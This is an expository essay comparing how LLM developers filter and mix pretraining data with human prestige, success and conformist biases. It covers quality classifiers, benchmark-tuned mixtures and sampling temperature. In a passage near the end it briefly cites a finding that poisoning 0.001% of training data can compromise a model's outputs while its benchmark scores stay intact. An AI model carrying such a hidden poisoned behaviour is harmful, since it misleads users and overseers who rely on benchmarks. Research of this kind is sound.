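Before a model can learn which sources to rely on, its developers discard most of the web, much of it using quality classifiers. Developers have often trained these classifiers to find pages resembling text that people already admire, such as Wikipedia, so prestige bias is the obvious human counterpart. Whether the comparison holds depends on which features of a page affect its score.

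### How developers build a quality classifier

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Developers choose a reference set, a fairly small collection of text that they consider good.
2. They add an equal number of ordinary web pages for contrast, and convert every document into a list of numbers that reflects its wording or meaning.
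3. They train a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart. Its score for a page, from 0 to 1, estimates how likely the page is to have come from the reference set.
4. They score the whole crawl, choose a cut-off, such as the top 10%, and train the language model on the pages above it.

The classifier learns to distinguish a reference set from ordinary pages, without any criteria for what makes text good. If the reference set consists of encyclopedia articles, any feature that sets them apart can raise a page's score, including their topics, their length and the absence of "I" and "you".

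An ideal classifier would give a document *x* the score

*s*(*x*) = *p*ᵣ(*x*) / (*p*ᵣ(*x*) + *p*ᵥ(*x*))

where *p*ᵣ is how common such documents are in the reference set and *p*ᵥ is how common they are on the web. Suppose explanations of physics make up 6% of the reference set and 1% of the web. They score 6/7, or about 0.86. If news reports make up 20% of both, they score only 0.5. News reports are more typical of the reference set, but physics explanations score higher because they are rarer elsewhere. So a page does well partly by being unlike the rest of the web.

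### From upvotes to marks out of five

OpenAI selected GPT-2's training data using Reddit scores rather than a classifier of this kind. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) describes training the model on WebText, a collection of millions of web pages. According to OpenWebText2's *WebText Background*, OpenAI collected every page that a Reddit post with a score of at least 3 had linked to by December 2017. OpenAI treated the score as a sign that other users had found the link interesting, "whether educational or funny".

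The three-point threshold was low, but Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) found in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* that 1% of the websites in an open reconstruction of WebText supplied 75% of its documents. The BBC and the *Guardian* supplied the most, with about 1.5% of the documents each.

For GPT-3, a year later, OpenAI wanted to use much more of the web, so it trained a classifier to find pages that resembled the Reddit-linked ones, Wikipedia articles or books. A page's chance of inclusion rose with its score, but there was no strict cut-off, so some low-scoring pages got in. Other developers used the same method with different reference sets. For its first LLaMA model, Meta used the pages that Wikipedia cites. DCLM, an influential open collection from 2024, used popular answers from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, and example instructions and answers, many of them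 written by language models.

FineWeb-Edu, another collection from 2024, used ratings instead of a reference set. Its makers had Llama 3 70B, a large language model, rate 450,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, according to *EngGPT2* (2026), the report on an open model that uses the collection. They then trained a much smaller model to predict the ratings, since running the large one on the whole web would have cost too much. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2026) reports that FineWeb-Edu matched the results of training on 350 billion tokens of unfiltered English with a tenth as many tokens.

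It is often easier to say which of two texts is better than to give either a mark. Wettig, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *QuRating*, therefore had GPT-3.5 compare 250,000 pairs of texts on each of four qualities: writing style, facts and trivia, educational value, and the expertise a reader would need. They converted the comparisons into ratings, much as chess federations convert game results, and trained a small model to predict the ratings. They then drew documents at random, with chances proportional to

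exp(*s* / τ)

where *s* is a document's rating in standard deviations and τ sets how strict the selection is. At τ = 2, which worked best overall, a document rated two standard deviations above another is about 2.7 times as likely to come up in a given draw. As τ approaches zero, only the top-rated documents get in. *Edu-QuRating* (2026) reports that newer educational ratings based on paired comparisons beat FineWeb-Edu in matched training runs, although with only one run of each.

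Recent open models combine these methods. Ettinger and colleagues rank pages within each topic for Olmo 3, so a page about fashion competes only with other pages about fashion. *IMU-1* (2026) describes a small model whose developers apply FineWeb-Edu's classifier to the DCLM collection, with a cut-off of 2.75 at first and 3.2 later in training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a much larger model, which the company Reflection released in November 2026. Its developers sort web pages into domains such as mathematics and code. They then have a language model score sample pages from 0 to 4, using a prompt written for each domain, and design filters based on the scores.

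### Whose writing scores well

Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt GPT-3's classifier from OpenAI's description and ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers. They could match each school to public data about its area, which is rarely possible for text on the web.

Articles from larger schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher, though each effect was modest. With other factors held constant, a school's average score was about one percentage point higher where local home values were twice as high, or where the share of adults with a degree was 17 percentage points higher. The effects add up for a school in a poor, rural area with few graduates, but all the measured factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools. Public schools scored slightly higher than private ones.

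The students' choice of topic mattered more. Among opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food. Doubling an article's length raised its score by 9 points, while using "I", "we" or "you" lowered it by 5. By these standards, a short page of dialogue in which the pirate captain boasts that only fools keep promises would probably score badly, and a long third-person article making the same case would probably score better.

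Gururangan and colleagues also compared the classifier's scores with three other measures of quality.

- **Factual reliability.** They scored 9,900 articles from reliable news outlets and 7,700 from unreliable ones, and found no significant difference.
- **Examiners' marks.** Across 12,100 essays from an English language exam, the correlation between marks and scores was only 0.12. The question mattered far more. Essays on whether advertisements exaggerate scored much higher than essays on whether to travel in a group, which tended to draw on personal experience.
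- **Literary prizes.** Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays scored lower than prize-winning novels and non-fiction, and lower even than fan fiction.

The result for news is the most worrying. An unreliable outlet can easily write in the style of a news report, and that style seems to be enough to get a high score from a quality classifier.

A larger audit looked at who writes web pages. Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page and used software to extract how their creators described themselves. They then ran ten filters, some for quality and some for language, on another page from each site. If a filter's scores had nothing to do with occupation, keeping the top 10% of pages would keep about 10% of the pages from each occupation, and dropping the bottom 10% would drop about 10%. The actual figures depended heavily on the reference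 set:

| Reference set | Most often kept in the top 10% | Most often dropped in the bottom 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit-linked pages | Game developers (43%) | Home inspectors (31%) |
| Wikipedia | Laureates (35%) | Wedding planners (21%) |
| Pages that Wikipedia cites | Correspondents (32%) | Quilters (25%) |
| Reddit-linked pages, Wikipedia and books | Correspondents (38%) | Home inspectors (33%) |

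A quality classifier's scores depend a good deal on subject matter. Reddit users share many links about software and games, so a classifier trained on those links scores writing about software and games highly. Home inspectors may write well about damp, but few Reddit users link to them, so the classifier will probably score their writing lower.

Pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower with every model-based quality filter that Lucy and colleagues tested. But organisations scored lower than individuals, although the researchers had expected the reverse because organisations can pay for professional writing. They also found no significant link between a country's wealth and the scores of its websites.

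Wettig and colleagues applied their own ratings to the same websites, again keeping a tenth of the pages. When they selected for required expertise, they kept 22% of the pages by postdoctoral fellows and 6% of those by people who called themselves "mommy". Selecting for educational value favoured teachers and worked against drummers and DJs. They drew pages at random, with higher-rated pages more likely to be drawn, which made their selection slightly more balanced than those Lucy and colleagues had studied. When they took only the top-rated pages instead, the differences between groups grew much larger.

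They also noticed that some pages with high educational ratings were only about education. For example, a page about a university can use words common in educational material without teaching the reader anything.

### What the scores measure

An educational score is supposed to reflect what a page teaches, so rewriting the page in another style should hardly change the score. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) tested this with 100,000 web pages. They told a language model to rewrite each page in the style of a Wikipedia article, keeping the information and changing only the presentation. They scored both versions with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and two similar ones from Nvidia.

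The average score from FineWeb-Edu's classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and the averages from the other two classifiers each rose by more than 0.4. Depending on the classifier, between 5% and 7% of the pages went from clearly failing to passing at the usual cut-off of 3. In a further test of FineWeb-Edu's classifier, average scores rose in all 26 subject areas.

Some of the rise may be deserved, since a good rewrite can make a muddled page easier to learn from. But the ratings the classifiers learn from also seem too high. Three people rated each of 100 pages using FineWeb-Edu's instructions, and their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than a language model's. The researchers picked pages whose scores changed most with rewriting, so the gap may be smaller for ordinary pages.

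Format may also explain an odd result from Turki and colleagues. They trained a classifier on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic text, then used it to score French pages. Its ranking correlated at 0.88 with that of a classifier trained on French, and a language model trained on the pages it selected did slightly better on average. Well-informed text may share features across languages. But the reference texts also shared formats, such as Wikipedia's layout and question-and-answer form, and Turki and colleagues say they can't tell whether the classifier learned those features or the formats.

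Nait Saada and colleagues found that, even if classifiers reward resemblance to a reference set, filtering helps mostly for reasons other than giving the model more text like that set. They trained small models on increasingly selective portions of a web crawl. Models trained on more selective portions generally did better on a test of school science questions. With most reference sets, however, the models' predictions of the reference text improved at first and then got worse as selectivity increased. Some of the models trained on the most selective portions predicted it less well than a model trained on the unfiltered crawl.

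The formula for the ideal score explains why. A strict cut-off keeps only pages that are much more typical of the reference set than of the web, so it also leaves out the more ordinary parts of the reference set, which tend to be less useful for the tests.

In another experiment, Nait Saada and colleagues used a classifier to pick the top 20% of the crawl. They then used that 20% as the reference set for a second classifier, which picked the top 1% of the crawl. A model trained on the 20% answered 50.1% of the test questions correctly, and one trained on the 1% answered 53.8%. The second selection was far stricter, which may account for much of the gain. Still, if resemblance to the reference set were what mattered, training on the reference set itself should have been hard to beat. They conclude that these classifiers help mainly by removing bad pages.

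They also doubt that the scores measure quality in any general sense. They damaged text by shuffling the words in some documents, and found that models trained on less damaged collections usually predicted more damaged collections better than models trained on the more damaged text did, as one would expect if cleaner text were easier to learn from. Models trained on text with high classifier scores had no such general advantage in predicting text with lower scores. High-scoring text seems to be a different kind of text that happens to suit the tests.

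### Whether deference finds the same pages

Linking to a website is a little like going to a neighbour for advice, so researchers can use links to test whether deference is a good guide to which pages are worth copying.

Ostendorff (2026), in *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, compared links with scores from ten classifiers. If a crawler could fetch only 10% of the available pages, starting with the sites most central in the link network would collect 0.7 to 1.8 times as many high-scoring pages as visiting sites in random order. A crawler given each site's share of high-scoring pages in advance would collect four to eight times as many as one using random order. Links and scores are therefore only weakly related.

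Language explains part of this. DCLM's classifier, trained on English text, gave the typical English site a score of 0.0005 and the typical non-English site 0.29. Among English sites alone, its scores rose very slightly with centrality.

A low classifier score doesn't prove that a page is useless, so a fairer test is to train models on the pages. *Craw4LLM* (2025) did this with a simulated crawl of 900 million English pages. Its baseline was a model trained on a classifier's top choices from the entire collection. Ostendorff reports that a model trained on the most-linked pages reached 69.5% of the baseline's performance, less than the 78.1% reached by crawling at random. Crawling by classifier score reached 95.3%.

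This result counts against deference, but links may be a poor measure of it. People link to shops, login pages and their own web designers for reasons unrelated to the quality of the writing. Copying a text takes a little more interest in it, which may be why Fang and colleagues found the number of copies useful for choosing texts. The usefulness of a link, copy or vote as a signal probably depends on why someone made it.

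Ostendorff also found that about half of the variation in classifier scores is between websites, and the rest is between pages on the same site. Three pages are enough for a useful estimate of how a site's other pages will score, so the scores look much like a reputation for the site, even though classifiers score pages one at a time.

### Whether to call it prestige bias

GPT-2's training text came from web pages linked in upvoted Reddit posts, a selection method very close to prestige bias. Upvotes are a second-order cue, like the bystanders' attention in the experiments with children. The match isn't perfect, because Reddit users vote on a post and may never notice who wrote the linked page.

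A classifier trained on admired text selects text that resembles it, whether or not anyone admires the text selected, so it follows prestige only indirectly. It is like a newcomer to a village who notices that the farmers everyone consults wear green coats, and then copies anyone in a green coat without checking whether anybody consults them.

This could reasonably be called prestige bias too. The coat is a first-order cue, like the prestigious accent in the experiment by Berl and colleagues, and the high school newspapers from richer areas seem to have benefited from something similar. Deference also matters at the start, when developers choose a reference set that people already respect. The small link between scores and occupational prestige fits this account.

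The argument against comparing quality classifiers with prestige bias is that a person's prestige applies to more or less everything they do. A farmer has the same prestige whether he is planting beans or buying a horse. A classifier scores the page, so the same writer can pass with an article on elections and fail with a poem. That is closer to content bias, and topic had some of the largest effects in the audits. If Nait Saada and colleagues are right, much of the benefit also comes from rejecting junk. That differs from prestige bias too, since a newcomer can avoid copying farmers whose fields are full of weeds without deferring to anyone.

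Educational ratings resemble prestige bias even less, because the language model that gives them is told to judge what a reader could learn. Style affects its ratings, as it does teachers' marks. "Prestige bias" is therefore a good description of how OpenAI chose GPT-2's training text and a defensible one for classifiers trained on Wikipedia, books or Reddit links. It is misleading for educational ratings, where "content bias, easily swayed by style" would be more accurate.

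### When the cue is wrong

If a newcomer copies a man because he wears a green coat and her crop fails, she has a reason to be more careful about using a coat to choose whom to copy next. Reddit users can vote down a link to a bad page, but votes cast after OpenAI collected its links had no effect on GPT-2.

A page that wrongly passes a classifier gets no such follow-up. Developers instead correct the whole classifier, by training models on the text it selects and comparing the results. Wettig and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on equal amounts of text chosen in different ways, and averaged their scores on ten tasks:

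| How they chose the text | Average score |
|---|---|
| At random | 44.9% |
| Resemblance to Wikipedia | 42.9% |
| Resemblance to books | 43.8% |
| Writing style | 45.0% |
| Educational value | 46.7% |
| At random, with 50% more text | 46.8% |

The figures suggest that looking like a respected source is a poor reason to include a page, and that a clear explanation is a better one. They don't show that GPT-3's classifier was useless, because it selected for resemblance by a different method. Few people are this careful in testing their own preferences for whom to copy.

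Reflection's developers test every proposed change to Beam's training recipe, including changes to the data mixture, on a series of models of increasing size. They accept a change only if it reliably reduces the computing needed to reach a given prediction accuracy without harming results on other tests. They also found that a common filter, based on rules about the form of a page, would have removed 80% to 88% of the web text on mathematics, code and science that they used.

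These checks catch only errors that affect test scores. Many of the tests are multiple-choice exams, and a model can do well on them without having read any poetry or advice from home inspectors. The tests may also favour certain classifiers unfairly. *Gaperon* (2025), a paper on a family of French and English models, reports an experiment that hid 35 documents containing test questions in a large collection and scored every document with four quality classifiers. In general, the classifiers known for producing better models from less text also ranked the hidden questions higher. Such a classifier may do well partly because it selects text that resembles the test questions or contains them.

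Even checking a classifier directly against human judgement can be misleading. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) describes two classifiers for Arabic text that achieved high accuracy on a sample of web pages but correctly identified none of the good ones. If nearly all the pages are bad, a classifier can achieve high accuracy by rejecting every page.

People have to look at what a classifier keeps and drops to find the remaining errors. Gururangan and colleagues had to rebuild GPT-3's classifier to audit it, and they published the audit two years after GPT-3 came out. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz warn that restyling propaganda could be enough to get it past a filter.

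## Data mixtures tuned to benchmarks compared with copying the successful

After using filters and classifiers to select pages, developers choose how much of each source to include in the training data. GPT-3's developers gave Wikipedia extra weight because they thought highly of it, according to *RegMix* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024). The Allen Institute used experiments to set the proportions for Olmo 3, giving more weight to text that improved results on benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. How closely this resembles success bias depends on whose results count.

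### Fitting a mixture to the scores

Testing many mixtures on full-sized models would cost far too much, so developers experiment on small ones. Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, describe the method they developed for Olmo 3:

1. They train a set of small models, each on a different mixture of the sources. These have 30 million parameters, about a thousandth as many as the largest Olmo 3 model.
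2. They measure each small model's loss on the correct answers to 52 tasks in mathematics, programming and common-sense question answering.
3. For each task, they fit a formula that predicts the loss from the mixture.
4. They find the mixture with the lowest predicted average loss and train the large model on it.

The formula for task *i* is

*f*ᵢ(*p*) = *c*ᵢ + exp(*a*ᵢ₁*p*₁ + … + *a*ᵢₘ*p*ₘ)

Here *p*₁ to *p*ₘ are the shares of the *m* sources, and the loss cannot fall below *c*ᵢ, whatever the mixture. Each *a* describes how one source affects the task, and the more negative it is, the more the source helps. With three sources, each task has four unknown numbers, so the fit needs at least four small models. Chen and colleagues recommend three times the minimum, which is twelve in this case.

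Suppose the three sources are stories, science pages and computer code, which make up 70%, 20% and 10% of the available text. The large model will train on as many tokens as the whole collection contains. There are two tasks, science questions and programming, and the fitted formulas (with floors of zero) are

science loss = exp(−2 × science share − 0.5 × story share)

programming loss = exp(−2 × code share)

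Stories help with science questions a quarter as much as science pages do, and only code helps with programming. The lowest average loss comes from half science pages, half code and no stories at all. But the model would then read each line of code five times, and too much repetition makes a model worse. Chen and colleagues therefore limit how often any text can repeat, which changes the answer:

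| Mixture | Stories | Science pages | Code | Predicted average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original proportions | 70% | 20% | 10% | 0.65 |
| Best with each text used at most twice | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0.52 |
| Best with each text used at most four times | 0% | 60% | 40% | 0.38 |
| Best with no limit | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0.37 |

Chen and colleagues saw the same pattern in real web text. As they relaxed the limit, the share of pages about software development rose and the share about literature fell. Literature had a larger share before mainly because there wasn't enough of the more helpful text.

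The mixture with the best predicted score did not perform best in practice. Predictions contain errors, and the top prediction is likely to be one whose errors make the mixture look better than it is, much as the top earner in Yaman and colleagues' simulations may only have been lucky. Chen and colleagues got better mixtures when they added a penalty for departing from the original proportions.

In a trial with 64 groups of text, billion-parameter models trained on a tuned mixture did about 12% better on the benchmark tasks than models trained on the original proportions. They matched the final performance of those models in a third of the training steps.

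Liu and colleagues had used a similar method two years earlier, with 512 very small models. Their data came from the Pile, an open collection whose makers had set the proportions by judgement. They tuned the mixture to predict ordinary web text better, because a model's loss on web text tracked its test results more closely than its loss on Wikipedia did. Models with a billion parameters averaged 47.3% on 14 tests with the tuned mixture and 45.1% with the makers' proportions. Training on the Pile's web pages alone gave 46.8%, so this simple rule achieved most of the improvement.

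### Balancing the sources without a test

Tuning a mixture to a set of tasks risks overfitting, which means doing well on those tasks at the expense of others. Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023) give this as a reason for using no test scores at all in *DoReMi*. They first train a small reference model on some starting mixture. They then train a second model of the same size and keep checking how far its loss on each source exceeds the reference model's. A source on which the second model lags gets more weight in the next step, according to the rule

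new weight ∝ old weight × exp(excess loss)

Suppose stories, science pages and code start with a third of the weight each, and the excess losses are 0.5, 0.1 and 0. After one step, the weights are about 44%, 29% and 27%. As the excess loss on stories falls, their weight stops growing. The final mixture is the average of the weights over the training run.

The method gives little extra weight to easy text, which a model learns quickly anyway, or to nearly random text, which the reference model can't predict either. On the Pile, the method raised the share of general web pages from 11% to 61% and cut Wikipedia from 9% to 7%. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the new mixture scored 6.5 percentage points higher on five question-answering and word-prediction tests than one trained on the original proportions. It also predicted all 22 of the Pile's sources better, including those whose share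 had fallen. On another collection, two rounds of the method did about as well as proportions that other developers had tuned to the tests.

Later work has also found a benefit. In *DataFlex* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the method beat default proportions on a newer model, both in predicting text and on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, it averaged 46.8%, although they had to adapt its published weights because their version of the Pile was missing five sources.

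All of these methods change how much of each source a model is trained on. Developers can also change how strongly the model adjusts to each source. For an ideal predictor, training on every mathematics page twice has the same effect as counting each error on those pages double. In a real training run of fixed length, the second pass leaves less time for other text. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Data Schedule*, trained models on seven parts general knowledge to one part mathematics. Raising the share of mathematics improved mathematics scores but lowered knowledge scores. Keeping the shares fixed and counting mathematics errors double improved both, from 27.7% to 38.6% on school mathematics problems and from 31.4% to 32.3% on MMLU.

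### Choosing documents by their use for a test

A mixture treats every document in a source alike, but developers can also choose individual documents to match a benchmark. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a direct method that uses more than 14,000 example questions, with answers, from ten standard benchmarks. For each question, the researchers rank a sample of 10 million web documents by how similar they are in meaning to the question. A document's score is its best rank for any question, so a document very close to one question scores better than one fairly close to many. The researchers then train a small classifier to recognise the top 10% of documents and run it on the whole collection.

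Models trained on the selected text matched models trained on the best existing selections using 36% to 55% of the computation. They matched models trained on unfiltered text using about a fifth.

In *Improving Pretraining Data Using Perplexity Correlations*, Thrush, Potts and Hashimoto (2024) selected text without training any language models for the purpose. They measured how well 90 public models each predicted text from nearly 10,000 websites. They selected a site if the models that did well on a benchmark also tended to predict its text well.

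Thrush and colleagues choose text from websites where the models that do better on a test also tend to predict the text better. Suppose models A, B and C come first, second and third on the test. For each pair of models, a site gains a point for every place by which the model with the better test result is ahead at predicting the site's text, or loses a point for every place by which it is behind. A recipe site where the models finish in the same order as on the test scores 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. A gossip site where A comes third, B first and C second scores −2 − 1 + 1 = −2. Thrush and colleagues take the highest-scoring sites first until they have enough text, then train a classifier on the result so that they can also select individual pages.

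In trials on eight tests, this method had an average rank of 1.75 among seven methods. Only DCLM's classifier, combined with a language filter set by hand for each test, ranked better, at 1.375. The advantage generally grew with model size, up to 1.4 billion parameters. But the method brought no benefit on text that DCLM's developers had already filtered heavily, because the correlations for different sites were then nearly the same.

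### Whether small winners win at full size

These experiments on small models are useful only if the mixture that suits a small model also suits a large one. Chen and colleagues trained small and large models on the same mixtures and compared how the mixtures ranked. The ranking from 30-million-parameter models had a correlation of 0.90 with the ranking from billion-parameter models. For one-million-parameter models, the correlation was only 0.73. Liu and colleagues had reported a correlation of 0.97 between the ranking predicted from their one-million-parameter models and the actual ranking of 64 larger ones. Chen and colleagues found from the public code that Liu's small models had closer to 15 million parameters, which may explain some of the difference.

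Training settings can matter as much as model size. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, compared 23 ways of preparing training text. Researchers usually give every small model the same settings to make the comparison fair. But developers of a large model tune the settings to the text they have chosen, so the relevant comparison is how well each text performs with its own best settings. In one case, slightly increasing the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the model, reversed the ranking of two versions of the DCLM dataset that differed in how thoroughly duplicates had been removed.

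Wang and colleagues suggest training the small models with a very low learning rate. This makes each adjustment to the model tiny, so the result depends mainly on whether the adjustments point in a useful direction and much less on whether they overshoot. With this change, the small models' ranking of the texts had a correlation above 0.95 with the ranking from models eight times as large whose settings had been tuned separately for each text.

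Some choices do change with size. Xie and colleagues got quite different weights when they set them using models with a billion parameters instead of 280 million. In the experiments with benchmark questions, small training runs did best on the top 3% of documents. The researchers project that runs with a thousand times as much computing would do best on about the top 30%, so a developer who kept the 3% cutoff at that scale would throw away a lot of useful text. The largest models in these comparisons have 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the evidence is weaker for much bigger models.

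### Whose success decides

Tuning a data mixture to benchmarks is closer to trial and error over sources than to success bias. A newcomer who copies the farmer with the fullest barn is guided by the farmer's own success. Developers train several models on different mixtures of sources and use their benchmark scores to choose the mixture for another model, without considering how successful the writers of each source are.

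Tuning a data mixture to benchmarks has an advantage over copying the successful, because it judges sources by what models learn from them. A brilliant hunter may be a poor teacher, and a newcomer who looks only at his kills won't find out until she has spent a season with him. Tuning to benchmarks can also reveal useful sources that nobody would have picked. In a simple analysis by Liu and colleagues, a larger share of philosophy papers seemed to improve the prediction of every other source in the Pile. The analysis used tiny models, so it is weak evidence about philosophy, but few developers would have thought to test it.

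People also use their own results to learn whom to copy, as the participants choosing between coloured squares did. Those participants received the rewards themselves and could later change whom they copied. Developers train the final language model on a data mixture chosen using benchmark scores, but the model doesn't receive those scores.

The method of Thrush and colleagues is closer to success bias because it starts from learners that have already succeeded. It is like finding out which almanac the farmers with good harvests know best, and then reading it. The risk is also similar, since good farmers may know an almanac well because every household has a copy, in which case reading it won't improve anyone's harvest.

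### Picking up what goes with success

People who copy the best hunter may copy his diet along with his arrows, whether or not the diet helps him hunt. Tuning a data mixture to benchmarks has a similar weakness, because when a source raises the scores, the model trains on more of everything in it. If programming forums improve the results, the model also reads more of the programmers' jokes and quarrels. Selecting individual documents leaves out some of this incidental text, but it fits the training data more closely to the benchmarks.

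The experiments with benchmark questions show what that can cost. When the researchers selected documents for LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, the model scored 75.5% on it but only 26.2% on MMLU, where guessing gets 25%. When they selected for MMLU, the scores were 59.2% and 53.0%. Selecting for all ten benchmarks together avoided such extremes, but the problem returned on a wider set of tests:

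| How they selected the text | Ten standard benchmarks | 39 other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| DCLM's classifier | 64.8% | 46.3% |
| Resemblance to the ten benchmarks | 66.5% | 44.2% |
| Resemblance to the 39 others | 65.0% | 46.4% |

The researchers call this an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it. They argue that other developers do the same thing more slowly when they try a filter, check the benchmark scores and adjust it. Copying a successful hunter's diet usually does a novice no harm, whereas the model that specialised in the ten benchmarks got worse at other tasks.

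The table also suggests that targeting many benchmarks is a remedy. Text selected for the 39 benchmarks did slightly better than DCLM's selection on the ten benchmarks it hadn't targeted. Increasing the number of target benchmarks from one to five didn't improve results on untargeted tests, but adding more than five did. Projections that large models need lighter filtering are also encouraging, because lighter filtering keeps more text that isn't useful for any particular test. In mixtures, the limits on repetition and the pull towards the original proportions have a similar effect.

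Developers also try to keep test questions out of the training text. In these experiments, the researchers used practice questions to select documents and deleted passages that overlapped with the real test questions. The deletions changed the average score by only 0.2 points, so the gains came mostly from text that resembled the tests rather than text that contained the answers.

### What the scores leave out

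A wider set of tests protects only the abilities that those tests measure. The 52 tasks that guided Chen and colleagues' mixtures test mathematics, programming and common-sense answers, so a source's effect on a model's honesty or kindness does not change its share of the mixture. Chen and colleagues suggest that the best mixtures may exclude topics such as adult content because they contribute little to the scores. Literature received a smaller share for much the same reason. A parent might want to keep a child away from adult content and encourage literature, but both are less useful for these tasks than pages about software.

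Harmful text can also enter the training data without lowering benchmark scores. *Data Optimization for LLMs* (Wu, 2026) cites a study in which poisoning as little as 0.001% of the training data reliably compromised a model's outputs, while its results on standard benchmarks did not fall. Liu and colleagues warn that an optimised mixture may underrepresent some kinds of text and lead to biased results on them.

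The worked example shows how tuning can change a model's character by accident. The best mixtures with looser limits on repetition contain no stories, so the training text loses both the pirate captain and the girl who outwits him. Whether the model becomes more or less likely to endorse breaking promises then depends on what scientists and programmers have written about promises.

Developers could also include character in the scores. Suppose they add a third task, which measures the model's loss on an honest character's answers, and stories help with it as much as science pages help with science questions. The best mixture becomes about 47% stories, 21% science pages and 32% code. The predicted average loss on the original two tasks, science and programming, rises from 0.38 to 0.52. The example also assumes that stories make a model more honest, which is uncertain because the same books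 contain both the captain's lines and the girl's. As one task among 53, a test of honesty would count for less than 2% of the average, so developers would have to give it extra weight for it to affect the mixture much.

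## Whether model outputs exaggerate majority views

The data mixture determines how often each view appears in a model's training text, but someone who asks the model a question gets only one answer. If 60% of the text on planting recommends planting early, the model might recommend it 60% of the time, 69% of the time or every time. A rate above 60% resembles conformist bias in people. An ideal next-token predictor has no such bias, but several later steps can change the probabilities.

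### Conformity as an exponent

Researchers often describe the strength of conformity with one number, *f*. If a share *x* of the people a learner observes have a variant, the learner adopts it with probability

*x*ᶠ / (*x*ᶠ + (1 − *x*)ᶠ)

*Analysing the Social Spread of Behaviour* (Firth, Albery and colleagues, 2020) uses a version of this formula to study how habits spread through groups of animals. Copying is unbiased when *f* is 1, where the probability equals *x*, and conformist when *f* is above 1.

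The formula amounts to raising the odds to the power *f*. If 60 farmers in 100 plant early, the odds are 1.5 to 1. With an *f* of 2 they become 2.25 to 1, so a newcomer has a 69% chance of planting early. If each generation copies the last in this way, the share of early planters rises from 60% to 69%, then 84%, then 96%, and passes 99% in the fourth round. Unbiased copying would leave it at 60%, apart from random variation.

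With more than two options, the probability of choosing one is its share raised to the power *f*, divided by the sum of all the options' shares raised to *f*. Suppose 40% of farmers plant in one week and the rest split evenly among six other weeks. With an *f* of 2, a newcomer chooses the most popular week 73% of the time, even though most farmers plant in other weeks.

Other formulas are possible. For example, a cautious farmer might change her practice only if three neighbours in a row disagree with her. In *Symmetric conformity functions make decision-making processes independent of the distribution of learning*, Jędrzejewski and Hernández (2024) note that experiments have not settled which formula describes people best.

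### How strongly people conform

"Conformity" has several meanings. *Conformity in mate choice* distinguishes copying the majority, copying it disproportionately often, and giving up one's own judgement because others disagree. Only disproportionate copying requires an *f* above 1. (Giving way to others in a conversation is a separate matter, for models as for people.)

*The when and who of social learning and conformist transmission* (Muthukrishna, Morgan and Henrich, 2016) draws on two earlier experiments with adults, one by Charles Efferson and colleagues (2008) and one by Thomas Morgan and colleagues (2012). In Efferson's experiment, some players tried the options and saw what they earned, while others saw only how many of those players had chosen each option. Some of these observers conformed much as the theory predicts, and earned far more by doing so. The rest, whom Efferson and colleagues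 called mavericks, did not respond to the numbers.

An average for the whole group can hide such differences. If half of a village copied with an *f* of 3 and the other half chose at random, a 60% majority would attract 64% of newcomers, and the village would look only slightly conformist.

Morgan and colleagues found that people relied more on others' answers when they were less confident in their own and when more demonstrators agreed. Muthukrishna and colleagues found stronger conformity when there were more options. This makes sense, because if 40% of people choose the same one of ten options, they probably have a reason.

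Some researchers doubt that conformist copying is common outside such experiments. Field studies often look for an S-shaped curve, in which learners adopt rare variants less often than their share of the population and common variants more often. *Conformity cannot be identified based on population-level signatures* argues that other kinds of copying can produce the same curve. For example, if newcomers copy only the village elders, all of whom plant early, they will seem to favour the majority disproportionately once most of the village plants early. *Sigmoidal Acquisition Curves Are Good Indicators of Conformist Transmission* defends the method.

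The laboratory studies avoid this problem because experimenters control what each person sees. They support an *f* above 1 for some people on some tasks, but not a single value for people in general.

### Temperature uses the same formula

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and a separate step then picks one. Most systems control this step with a setting called temperature, *T*, dividing the model's raw scores by *T* before converting them into probabilities. Because each probability is proportional to the exponential of its score, this is the same as raising each original probability to the power 1/*T* and rescaling the results to add up to 100%.

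When the answer is a single choice, temperature is therefore the conformity formula with *f* = 1/*T*. The table applies it to the planting example and to the villain who answers "No" when asked whether people should keep their promises:

| Temperature | *f* | "Early" (60% of the text) | "No" (30% of the text) | "No" after "fool" (77% of the text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 55% | 40% | 65% |
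| 1 | 1 | 60% | 30% | 77% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 69% | 16% | 92% |
| 0.25 | 4 | 84% | 3% | 99% |
| Always the likeliest answer | No limit | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Lowering the temperature makes the villain's answer rarer in ordinary text but more common after the word "fool", where it was already the most likely answer. A low temperature favors whatever is most likely in the current context, so it can't replace a preference for copying good demonstrators.

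Temperature is also less flexible than human conformity. The people in Morgan's experiments relied on others more when they were unsure, whereas a fixed temperature applies the same exponent to every question, whether it is about spelling or morals.

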